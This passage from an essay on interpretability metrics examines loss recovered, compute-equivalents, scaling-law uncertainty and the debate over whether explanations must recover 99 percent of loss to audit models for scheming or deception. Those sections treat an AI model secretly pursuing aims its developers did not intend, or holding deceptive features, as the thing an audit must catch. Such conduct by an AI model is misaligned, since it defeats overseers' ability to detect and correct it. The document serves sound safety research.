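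The compute-equivalent of a given rise in loss also depends on whether training data is cut alone or together with model size. In the corrected fit, keeping Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters but training on a tenth of the tokens raises the loss by 0.099 nats. Reducing size and data together to save the same amount of compute raises it by 0.080 nats. Anyone reporting a compute-equivalent should specify which reduction they mean.

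### It does not transfer between places in the network

The same Gemma researcher also objected that the measure is hard to compare across sites. Replacing an attention layer's output usually affects the loss much less than replacing the residual stream, however good the explanation is.

The Gemma-7B gaps, converted with the corrected Chinchilla curve, give a rough illustration of how misleading compute-equivalents can be. Deleting the attention output at layer 13 leaves a gap of 0.014 nats, which would have a compute-equivalent of 62 percent even though nothing has been explained. The SAE at that site (0.0076 nats) would get 77 percent, and the residual-stream SAE (0.21 nats) less than 1 percent. Gemma's own curve would give different figures, but comparing the sites would be just as unfair to the residual-stream SAE.

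The researcher later withdrew this objection, because one can rescale the compute figure so that deleting the component scores zero. In the example, the attention SAE would score (77 − 62)/(100 − 62), or about 39 percent. Rescaling makes sites easier to compare, but it requires a choice of baseline, which the compute-equivalent was meant to avoid. Another participant replied that every measure based on reconstruction has this difficulty, since different parts of a network carry information of different importance. The problem mostly disappears if researchers replace the whole network, which is the case that matters most for vouching for a model.

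### It depends on the assumed irreducible loss

Nobody can observe the irreducible loss directly, so it has to be estimated from the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues give their estimate a standard error of 0.03 nats, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which fits reducible loss against compute for several architectures, lists the choice of irreducible loss among its main sources of uncertainty.

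Correcting the published Chinchilla coefficients changes the compute-equivalent proportionally more for large gaps. For a gap of 0.02 nats, the correction lowers it from 60 to 51 percent. For a gap of 0.2 nats, the correction roughly halves it, from 2.1 to 1.0 percent.

Extrapolating to larger models is much less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but when fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions for larger ones got worse as the difference in compute grew. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) looked for alternative curves that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest training compute, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed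 by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

Uncertainty about the irreducible loss is a serious problem for setting a threshold in nats for a model that does not exist yet. It matters much less for measuring an explanation of an existing model. The developer knows that model's loss and compute, and the altered network's loss will normally fall between the losses of models already trained, so the developer can interpolate between them without estimating the irreducible loss.

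Even a precise compute-equivalent covers only pretraining, so it omits any compute the developer spent on reinforcement learning. The altered network may also behave differently from the smaller model whose loss it matches.

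## How loss relates to what a model can do

The compute-equivalent identifies a smaller model that predicts text as well as the altered network. It does not show how the smaller model's abilities differ from the original's, because equal changes in loss do not produce equal changes in ability.

The loss is an average over every token, but a given ability may affect very few of them. A skill that reduces the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million lowers the average by only 0.000005 nats, so a gap of 0.01 nats could mean that 2,000 such skills are missing. If one token in 25 is a comma, predicting commas 0.25 nats worse would produce the same gap.

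In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed three accounts of how models gain abilities as their loss falls. They worked with models far weaker than today's. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published loss figures for much more capable models.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and nearly the same design. They tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against training loss. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained on a lot of text did about as well as a larger one trained on less if their losses were equal.

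On eight of the datasets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Two of these four consist of exam questions and two of math word problems. On MMLU, the English exam benchmark, accuracy stayed near the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options while the loss was above this threshold.

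Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Writing $\eta$ for the threshold, performance above chance is

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as the loss $L$ falls. Suppose a model on this curve has a loss of 2.1, and an explanation raises it to 2.2. The explanation would recover 99 percent of the loss against a baseline 10 nats above the model. If the altered network followed the same curve, it would also have lost everything the model had gained on MMLU.

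A damaged model might not follow the curve, since Du and colleagues studied only undamaged models trained in the ordinary way. Even among ordinary models, the relation between loss and performance has limits. They cite earlier work in which models with equal pretraining loss but different architectures performed differently after further training. In another study they cite, when the training text changed, models with lower perplexity were not always better at learning from examples in a prompt. They also warn that larger models may have no further thresholds of this kind.

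### Jumps that come from all-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a problem has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If only a fully correct answer counts, the success rate is $p^5$, which goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. Giving credit for each correct digit would show steady improvement instead.

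A small gap in loss can mean a large drop in success. If an answer has $n$ tokens, all of which must be right, and the model's average loss on them is $\ell$ nats, the chance of producing the answer is $e^{-n\ell}$. A replacement that adds $\Delta$ nats per token multiplies that chance by $e^{-n\Delta}$. For an answer of 100 tokens, a gap of 0.001 nats lowers the chance of success by about 10 percent, a gap of 0.01 lowers it by 63 percent, and a gap of 0.1 divides it by about 22,000. Few tasks are this strict, because most accept many wordings. The gap on an answer's tokens may also be well above or below the average over ordinary text.

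All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the MMLU result, because the threshold also appeared when Du and colleagues repeated their analysis with two continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all four options, improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving every option a probability of one quarter.

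In a LessWrong discussion, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, one commenter raised a different objection, that a smooth perplexity curve doesn't show at what level a particular ability will appear, and that perplexity is only a proxy for the abilities people care about. This matters for vouching for a model even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about how abilities develop, because a model that gets most steps of a cyberattack right may do no harm, while a slightly better one may complete the attack.

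### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly. In this account, a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each either learned or not. The network learns the most frequently useful skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the $k$-th most frequently useful skill matters for a share $p_k$ of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

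In the simplest version, every token depends on exactly one skill and costs $b$ nats before the network learns that skill and $a$ nats afterwards. After the network has learned $n$ skills, its loss is

$$L_n = a\sum_{k \le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The average falls smoothly even though each skill arrives all at once. Solving for $n$ shows how many skills correspond to a given loss:

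$$n \propto (L_n - a)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A 10 percent rise in reducible loss corresponds to 24 percent fewer skills if $\alpha$ is 0.35, about the size exponent in the corrected Chinchilla fit, and to 61 percent fewer if $\alpha$ is 0.1. The missing skills are the ones needed least often to predict text.

The clearest evidence came from an artificial problem in which Michaud and colleagues gave networks many separate small tasks that occurred with different frequencies. The networks learned each task abruptly, while their average loss fell as a power law. In real language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly as the models got larger, but on others it fell gradually, perhaps because those tokens depend on several skills.

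The model describes the order in which a network learns skills, but a substitution doesn't necessarily remove them in reverse order. An explanation that slightly damages every skill can have the same average loss gap as one that preserves the common skills and omits thousands of rare ones.

### OpenAI's figures for its own models

A small difference in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. On the scale that Pachocki published in November 2026, which uses log-perplexity on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 is at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

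The Chinese-language report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists more of the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason effectively step by step, and models below 0.8 had transformative abilities in cybersecurity and higher mathematics. Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the irreducible loss of the test text, and that very small improvements near it could bring large gains in intelligence.

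These figures make a high percentage of loss recovered look much less reassuring. Guessing uniformly among 200,000 tokens, roughly the vocabulary OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o, costs $\ln 200{,}000$, or 12.2 nats. If an explanation raised the loss of the mathematics model from 0.76 to GPT-4's 0.91, it would recover

$$\frac{12.2 - 0.91}{12.2 - 0.76} \approx 98.7\text{ percent}$$

The gap would be as large as the improvement in prediction from GPT-4 to a model that solves open problems in mathematics. Halving the vocabulary would barely change the score, to 98.6 percent. If the baseline were twice the original loss, the same gap would give a score of 80 percent.

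The table extends the calculation to other OpenAI models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from 机器之心, lists the more precise losses and the ability scores, both of which are Kaplan's. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The third column gives the loss recovered by an explanation that raised GPT-6.2 Astra's loss to that of the model in the row.

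| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Loss recovered | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 98.0% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 98.7% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 98.8% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 98.8% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 98.8% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 99.0% | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 100% | 176.4 |

Requiring an explanation to recover 99 percent of the loss would allow a gap of about 0.11 nats, which is nearly the difference in loss between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. An explanation that raised a future model's loss from 0.69 to 0.76 would recover 99.4 percent, although Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear between those two levels.

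An altered network with GPT-4's loss would not necessarily have GPT-4's abilities. An altered network might also still prove theorems while predicting variable names and line breaks badly. As an extreme example, Ivanov notes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that could never write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, however good its other abilities were. Kaplan argues that developers could also worsen a model's pretraining loss with almost no harm to its final performance, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. So with a score of 98.7 percent, an altered network could have lost the mathematical ability or kept nearly all of it.

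### How fast the loss is falling

Cotra and Denain's trend for OpenAI's models offers another way to judge a gap in loss, by how long the models would take to improve by that much. A fall of 0.15 nats would take almost seven years at the pace before early 2026 and about one year at the faster pace since then. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, the research organisation that published the analysis, now estimates the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

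The faster pace may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research, which fits this account. A gap of 0.15 nats would represent several years of progress at the older rate.

Gains in ability have not sped up at the same times as falls in loss. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on three of four measures sped up around the time that developers began using much more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. OpenAI's loss hardly changed during that period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years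 later. When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a matching acceleration.

According to Techkoll, METR researchers' tentative explanation is that models also differ in how effectively they use a large number of output tokens, and that progress on this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, which is consistent with this explanation.

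### Equal loss and unequal ability

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model with little change in its pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between the two models to reinforcement learning. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 27 points higher than o3, and its loss is 0.141 nats lower, a drop about 70 times as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3.

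A model with lower loss can also be less capable. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on pretraining loss could block GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3. Kaplan reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different code, so the 0.279 isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures.

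These are the losses of the base models, before reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that developers can build finished models of very different ability from base models that predict text equally well. We can't tell from it how well the finished o3 predicts code, or how large a gap an explanation of o3 would have.

杨 reports Pachocki's view that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw out abilities latent in the base model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and later training as giving the model access to it. Raschka also finds it remarkable how well log-perplexity still tracks real-world performance. If this view is right, the base model's loss is a good measure of potential. But the finished model uses abilities that the base model left mostly unused, and an explanation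 also has to cover whatever parts of the network bring this about.

Ivanov estimated how much ability can improve at a fixed base-model loss. The analysis covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models with downloadable parameters that reason at length before answering. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a straight-line formula to their scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index:

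$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L_{\text{base}} + \beta_2 t$$

Here $L_{\text{base}}$ is the log-perplexity of the base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and $t$ is the release date of the finished model. The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the scores ($R^2 = 0.90$). The estimate of $\beta_2$ is 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so improvement at fixed loss was 52 percent as fast.

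A base model with the same loss would have supported a finished model about 10 points better after 18 months. The 90 percent fit uses both loss and date, so it doesn't show how accurate loss is alone. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The analysis covers 19 models, so restricting it to one developer could change the estimate considerably, although 52 percent stayed within the error bars in every variation Ivanov tried.

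### Tokenizers, code and small test sets

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic also have measurement problems, starting with tokenizers. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that equally capable models can have different losses because of their vocabulary size and how their tokenizers split text.

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer. A model with a loss of 0.91 nats per token on a text of 1,000 tokens has a total loss of 910 nats. If another tokenizer split the same text into 900 tokens, a model that gave the text the same probability would have a loss of 1.01 nats per token. The difference of 0.10 nats is two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and the mathematics model. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this.

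This problem doesn't affect the residual loss gap, because the original and altered networks use the same tokenizer on the same text. It returns when someone applies one model's threshold in nats to another model. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, makes such thresholds easier to compare.

Critics have also questioned using code as the test text. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so a model's loss on code might fall faster than its general ability improves. Ivanov tested this by measuring perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly, and the choice of text hardly affected the main estimate, though results on individual datasets did not always agree as closely.

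That last finding supports an earlier warning by Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) that a model's fit to one kind of text may not carry over to others. For this reason, their benchmark, Paloma, measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code. Reporting an explanation's gap separately for each kind of text would expose some of the failures that a small average hides.

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of its curve could be an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts but considers possible. Scoring every model on the same sample makes comparisons between them less noisy, but it doesn't make the sample more representative. An error of a few hundredths of a nat would be small compared with the 0.15 nats between GPT-4 and the mathematics model, but it would exceed the entire gap allowed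 by a threshold of 0.01.

### Measuring the gap on the finished model's own work

A loss gap measured on ordinary pretraining text can miss abilities that reinforcement learning added or brought out. Predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article seldom requires planning a long attack on a computer network, so if an explanation leaves out the mechanism for such planning, the loss on the article may hardly change. To vouch for a model, researchers therefore also need to test the explanation on the kind of work the finished model does.

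They can start by giving the original model realistic tasks and recording everything it writes, including its reasoning and its commands to other software. They then run the altered network over the same transcripts and measure how much less probability it gives to each recorded token. If the original model drew the tokens at random from its own probabilities $p$, and the altered network assigns probabilities $q$, the expected gap at each position is

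$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[\ln p(v) - \ln q(v)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

On the model's own outputs, then, the loss gap is on average the same as the KL divergence.

A small gap per token can add up over a long piece of work. Over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, 0.001 nats per token comes to 10 nats, so the altered network typically gives the whole transcript about 1/22,000 of the probability the original model gave it. The altered network might still solve the problem another way, or it might make one early mistake and never recover. Measuring loss on the recorded transcript can't distinguish these outcomes, because the altered network predicts each token from the original model's previous tokens instead of its own.

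To find out what the altered model can do, researchers have to let it attempt the tasks and compare its success rate with the original's. If the original can break into a test computer network and the altered version can't, either the explanation is missing something the attack needs or the substitution has damaged it, even if the loss on web pages has barely changed.

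## The argument that explanations must recover 99 percent or more

Greenblatt arrived at the 99 percent figure in 2023 by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, after Nanda had offered an attention head in GPT-2-small as an example of a part of a network that researchers understood well. The head discourages the model from repeating words it has already seen. Researchers working with Nanda could account for 77 percent of its effect on the loss, or 30 to 40 percent with a more specific explanation. Shlegeris replied that 30 to 40 percent was not a complete explanation, and that the right standard might be "many nines of reliability".

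Shlegeris mainly objected to the scale used to score explanations. If replacing a part with its average output counts as zero percent, GPT-2-small is already most of the way to GPT-4, so an explanation could score very well without covering anything that makes the larger model smart. Greenblatt estimated how high the score would need to be, using a baseline that predicts from token frequencies alone or also uses the previous token. If an explanation of GPT-4 recovers less than about 98 percent of the loss on web text against such a baseline, the altered network predicts no better than GPT-3.5. Greenblatt called the 99 percent threshold "napkin math" and said the figures needed checking.

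Laid out as premises, the argument is:

1. The abilities that make a frontier model dangerous are ones that its predecessors lack.
2. The difference in loss between the frontier model and its predecessor is only about 1 to 2 percent of the distance from the frontier model to a simple baseline.
3. An explanation whose gap is larger than this difference could therefore leave out all of the new abilities.
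4. The size of the gap does not show whether the explanation leaves them out.

The score can count as evidence about the new abilities only if the gap is smaller than the difference between the two models, which requires recovering about 99 percent of the loss.

The ambitious uses Greenblatt had in mind were auditing a model for scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and supervising superhuman models whose actions people cannot follow. In a later comment under the dialogue, Greenblatt added that the 99 percent refers to loss recovered by an explanation a person can understand, and that the right figure for a practical task could be much higher or much lower.

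### Are the dangerous abilities the new ones?

Greenblatt worried that an explanation recovering 90 percent of performance would cover only things that "didn't present a safety concern". People had used GPT-3.5 and its predecessors widely without a catastrophe, so those models' capabilities were probably not what an auditor should fear most. Shlegeris made the same point about the future, saying that interpretability would eventually have to deal with properties of transformative models that the models of 2023 lacked.

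This is more convincing for abilities than for aims. Breaking into a well-defended computer network takes skills that older models lacked, but deceiving someone may not. Nanda expected deception to consist of many small features, continuous with how a model represents social behaviour in general. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter, suggested that a language model has to learn how human liars operate to predict text about them, and might then use the same mechanism itself. If either is right, a model that nobody considers dangerous could already have much of what it needs to deceive.

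If so, the premise is partly wrong, but that doesn't justify a lower threshold. An explanation with a gap of 2 percent could still omit a mechanism built from old abilities. The auditor would just no longer have a reason to look mainly at what the newest model has gained.

### How large is the difference in loss?

Greenblatt's rough estimate has held up well. On the code sample for which OpenAI published losses in 2026, GPT-3.5's loss is 0.08 nats higher than GPT-4's. That gap is 1.3 percent of the distance from GPT-4 to a token-frequency baseline, assuming as before that the baseline's loss is 7 nats. If the baseline also used the previous token and its loss fell to 5 nats, the gap would be 2.0 percent. The agreement is only approximate because code is not web text.

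Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the GPT-2-small attention head, suggested that dangerous abilities might arrive suddenly. If the next model improves on its predecessor by much more than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, an explanation can have a correspondingly larger gap and still leave the network predicting better than the predecessor. Greenblatt understood the intuition but doubted it would make much difference.

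The later loss figures support Greenblatt's doubt. Between GPT-4 and the OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, the loss fell by 0.15 nats, which is 2.4 percent of the distance to a 7-nat baseline. Treating that improvement as one jump lowers the break-even score from 98.7 to 97.6 percent. The break-even score would fall to 90 percent only if GPT-4's successor had a loss of about 0.23 nats, far below anything OpenAI has reported.

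Because of reinforcement learning, 99 percent may be too lenient for reasoning models. For GPT-4o and the much more capable o3, whose base models have almost the same loss, the same calculation would put the break-even score at 99.97 percent. The estimate of 1 to 2 percent therefore suits GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much better than it suits reasoning models.

### Nanda's few crucial places

Nanda called the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 "a compelling point" but thought much of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from a 1 percent improvement everywhere. Nanda cited the quantization model in support but noted that its evidence came from much smaller models.

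Suppose the whole improvement of 0.08 nats comes from one token in 50, so that the newer model is 4 nats better on those tokens. An explanation that omits the improvement raises the average loss by only 0.08 nats, but it raises the loss on those tokens by 4 nats, which is easy to detect. So if Nanda is right, averaging the loss over ordinary text is a poor way to find the missing abilities. Researchers who know which tokens depend on those abilities can measure the loss there instead, and they can learn something even from an explanation that recovers less than 99 percent.

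Shlegeris proposed a test along these lines. Researchers would pick tasks on which a large model is vastly better than a small one, then use an explanation derived from the large model to raise the small model's performance enough to close 80 percent of the gap. Nanda suggested a version with hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Researchers would look for a circuit that preserves 80 percent of the large model's advantage when they replace all activations outside it with activations from other inputs. A score of 80 percent would be impressive here, because the small model's performance counts as zero.

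Nobody in the dialogue expected this to be easy. Greenblatt thought it would be far harder than any previous work in the field, and said that even learning how a model with 2 billion parameters writes code would be "super hard". Nanda pointed out that a large enough circuit will always recover 80 percent, so the interesting question is whether a small one can. Exam questions also depend on factual knowledge that is probably spread over many MLP layers. Studying one pair of prompts would narrow the task, but the results would include influences that normally average out over many prompts, such as "John" being a more common name than "Mary".

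Conmy likewise argued that performance on the full range of text doesn't matter if researchers judge sparse autoencoders on narrow tasks. Greenblatt agreed in principle. He estimated that GPT-4 solves 50 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, and that GPT-3.5 solves 20 percent. An explanation that solved 40 percent would therefore capture two-thirds of GPT-4's advantage. But Greenblatt expected preserving 80 percent of performance on such a task to be much harder than recovering 80 percent of the loss on web text, because a correct program depends on many things at once. Accepting a lower percentage on these problems therefore wouldn't let weak explanations pass, and a good score would be evidence about abilities that GPT-3.5 lacks.

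### What the average leaves open

Greenblatt accepted that an explanation with a large gap might cover much of what is special about GPT-4, but argued that "we can't know that" from the percentage. Nanda's objection doesn't answer this point, because measuring at the crucial places requires evidence beyond the percentage.

An explanation can recover the full loss on average and still be wrong. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes cases in which causal scrubbing passes a false hypothesis because the swaps make the network do better on some inputs and worse on others, and the errors cancel. For example, if a replacement were 0.5 nats worse on a tenth of the inputs and about 0.056 nats better on the rest, the average gap would be zero, but the explanation could still be missing an ability that matters on that tenth. Comparing the losses input by input helps with this problem, while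 raising the threshold does not.

The 99 percent argument establishes only that if an explanation's gap exceeds the difference between the two models, the score alone gives no assurance that the explanation covers anything new. The explanation may still be useful, and other tests might show that it covers the dangerous parts. Even a score above the threshold doesn't prove coverage, because errors may cancel out and a single dangerous ability may account for a tiny part of the difference.

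### Measuring from an older model instead

Nanda asked whether researchers could avoid the problem by reporting the percentage of the difference in loss between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that an explanation recovers. Shlegeris answered that this is "just a rescaling" of the percentage measured from token frequencies. Researchers would still have to determine how high the new percentage must be.

The algebra bears this out. If $L$ is the original loss, $B$ the old baseline's loss and $B'$ the new baseline's loss, a score of $s$ on the old scale becomes

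$$s' = 1 - (1-s)\,\frac{B-L}{B'-L}$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats and an explanation of it leaves a gap of 0.05 nats. The explanation recovers 99 percent of the model's improvement over a token-frequency baseline with a loss of 7 nats, 95 percent of that over an old model at 3 nats, and 50 percent of that over its immediate predecessor at 2.1 nats.

Rescaling does make the score easier to interpret. With the immediate predecessor as the baseline, zero means that the altered network predicts no better than the model before it. If the new model's improvements simply add up and the altered network never predicts better than the original, a positive score is the minimum share of the improvement that the explanation retains, even if the whole gap falls on the new abilities. The table rescales the score for GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 as the predecessor and token frequencies again at an assumed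 7 nats.

| Loss recovered against token frequencies | Gap (nats) | Loss recovered against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.122 | −52% |
| 99% | 0.061 | 24% |
| 99.5% | 0.030 | 62% |
| 99.9% | 0.006 | 92% |
| 99.99% | 0.0006 | 99% |

An explanation that just passes the 99 percent test could therefore omit three-quarters of what GPT-4 gained over GPT-3.5. At 99.9 percent, it could omit only 8 percent of that gain, but the omitted part might still include a skill that matters on one token in a million. Shlegeris is right that changing the baseline doesn't determine how much of the improvement an explanation can safely miss.

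### Is 99 percent attainable?

Nanda was "unconvinced that you need anything like 99%", but admitted that being convinced would make Nanda notably less optimistic about the field. This was partly because Nanda expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, and would be astonished if an explanation reached 99 percent. Nanda also suspected that clumsy substitution causes some of the lost performance, which Shlegeris disputed.

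The difficulty of meeting this standard is a reason to expect failure, but it doesn't affect whether the premises are true. Greenblatt had reached a similar picture of models from unpublished experiments. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe his attempt to find out how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". Greenblatt chose this behaviour because it accounts for a relatively large part of the loss, whereas researchers often pick behaviour that looks easy to explain. He split the computation into the separate effects of individual words, then of pairs, then of larger combinations, and read a lot of web text along the way. He found many small rules. One gave a word more weight if it was capitalised, and others subtracted corrections from the sum. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training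 another model.

Greenblatt's lesson was that researchers can correctly identify a mechanism but overestimate its importance. A researcher may find that strengthening Y changes X and conclude that the model computes X using Y. Often Y is only part of the computation, and a long tail of other mechanisms does the rest. According to the podcast discussion, people make this mistake because they don't ask what fraction of the effect their mechanism accounts for. Nanda and Greenblatt agree that models contain many messy heuristics. Nanda infers that researchers should look for uses of interpretability that don't require 99 percent explanations, while Greenblatt infers that the ambitious uses are probably out of reach.

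### Wentworth's working rule and Shah's doubt

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on the dialogue, reached about the same number for a different reason. He wants interpretability researchers to look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the network. They could then ignore every other influence on that part, but only if the set leaves little of the outcome unexplained. Otherwise, something outside the set still matters.

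Wentworth called 99 percent "a reasonable day-to-day heuristic" and added that many nines might be necessary where a lot of information is involved. The standard applies to findings about one part of a network. Researchers could meet it for one part at a time, learning something from each, long before they could explain the whole model. Wentworth's support for the standard therefore does not depend on the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

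Rohin Shah, another commenter, replied that researchers already look for small sets of variables and that the hard part is reaching 99 percent while keeping the set small. Wentworth suggested repeatedly investigating whatever an explanation misses until it reaches 99 percent. Shah said that people had tried this with existing methods, and that a circuit that recovers 99 percent of the loss has to include a large fraction of the model. He guessed that the models really are that messy. Wentworth had "the opposite expectation" and blamed the large circuits on primitive methods.

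Shah was nevertheless optimistic about interpretability, because he was not convinced that explanations must recover 99 percent to be of practical benefit. But he shared Greenblatt and Shlegeris's pessimism about enumerative safety, in which researchers list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. His doubt is therefore compatible with a high threshold for vouching for a model in this way, though it counts against judging all interpretability by that threshold.

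Sam Marks, who also works on interpretability, guessed that most researchers in the field hold a view like Shah's. Marks thought that few of them believe their work depends on explaining nearly all of a model's performance, though they sometimes say it does when they misunderstand the question. If that is right, the argument for 99 percent mostly undermines claims about auditing whole models, since much everyday research doesn't depend on explaining that much.

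### Higher thresholds for showing that something is absent

Nanda thought that researchers would need "a 99.9% style bar" for enumerative safety. They would have to show that the model has no deceptive features, and any feature missing from their list could be deceptive.

Shlegeris doubted that there is one threshold. He suggested asking how strongly the evidence favours the model being safe, as a function of the proportion of features that researchers have explained. A simple calculation shows what such a function could look like. Suppose an unsafe model has exactly one dangerous feature, the explanation covers a share $c$ of all features at random, and researchers always recognise the dangerous one if it is on their list. They will then miss it with probability $1-c$. Finding nothing is certain if the model is safe, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is

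$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{unsafe})} = \frac{1}{1-c}$$

If researchers thought a model had a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, checking 90 percent of its features and finding nothing unsafe would lower that estimate to about 1.1 percent. Checking 99 percent would lower it to 0.11 percent, and 99.9 percent to 0.011 percent. Each extra nine makes the evidence ten times stronger, so 99 percent is not a special threshold. The coverage needed depends on how suspicious the researchers were at the start and how much risk they will accept.

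Real evidence would be weaker, because the missing features are unlikely to be a random sample. If a dangerous feature is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to be missing from the list, covering 99 percent of features gives a likelihood ratio of only 10. It is also doubtful that researchers would recognise the dangerous feature if it were on the list. Greenblatt thought it unlikely that interpretability would ever justify more than a tenfold update against scheming, even if the research went well.

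The share of features in this calculation also measures something different from the share of loss recovered. An explanation could list 90 percent of a model's features and still recover 99.9 percent of its loss if the missing features are rarely active. Recovering a high share of the loss therefore doesn't show that an explanation covers enough features for enumerative safety.

### Stating the demand in training compute

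Greenblatt's argument was about compute from the start, and in the dialogue he recommended what amounts to the compute-equivalent. One project he proposed was to measure "the training compute explained" by the best English explanations of randomly chosen dictionary entries. He would also have been very impressed by explanations of arbitrary parts of GPT-2-medium if applying such explanations to every part left the model performing as well as GPT-2-small.

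In April 2024, Greenblatt said he would bet against mild changes to sparse autoencoders leading to short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75 percent of the training compute of a model's components. He gave ambitious interpretability a roughly 5 percent chance of fully succeeding before AI massively speeds up the research.

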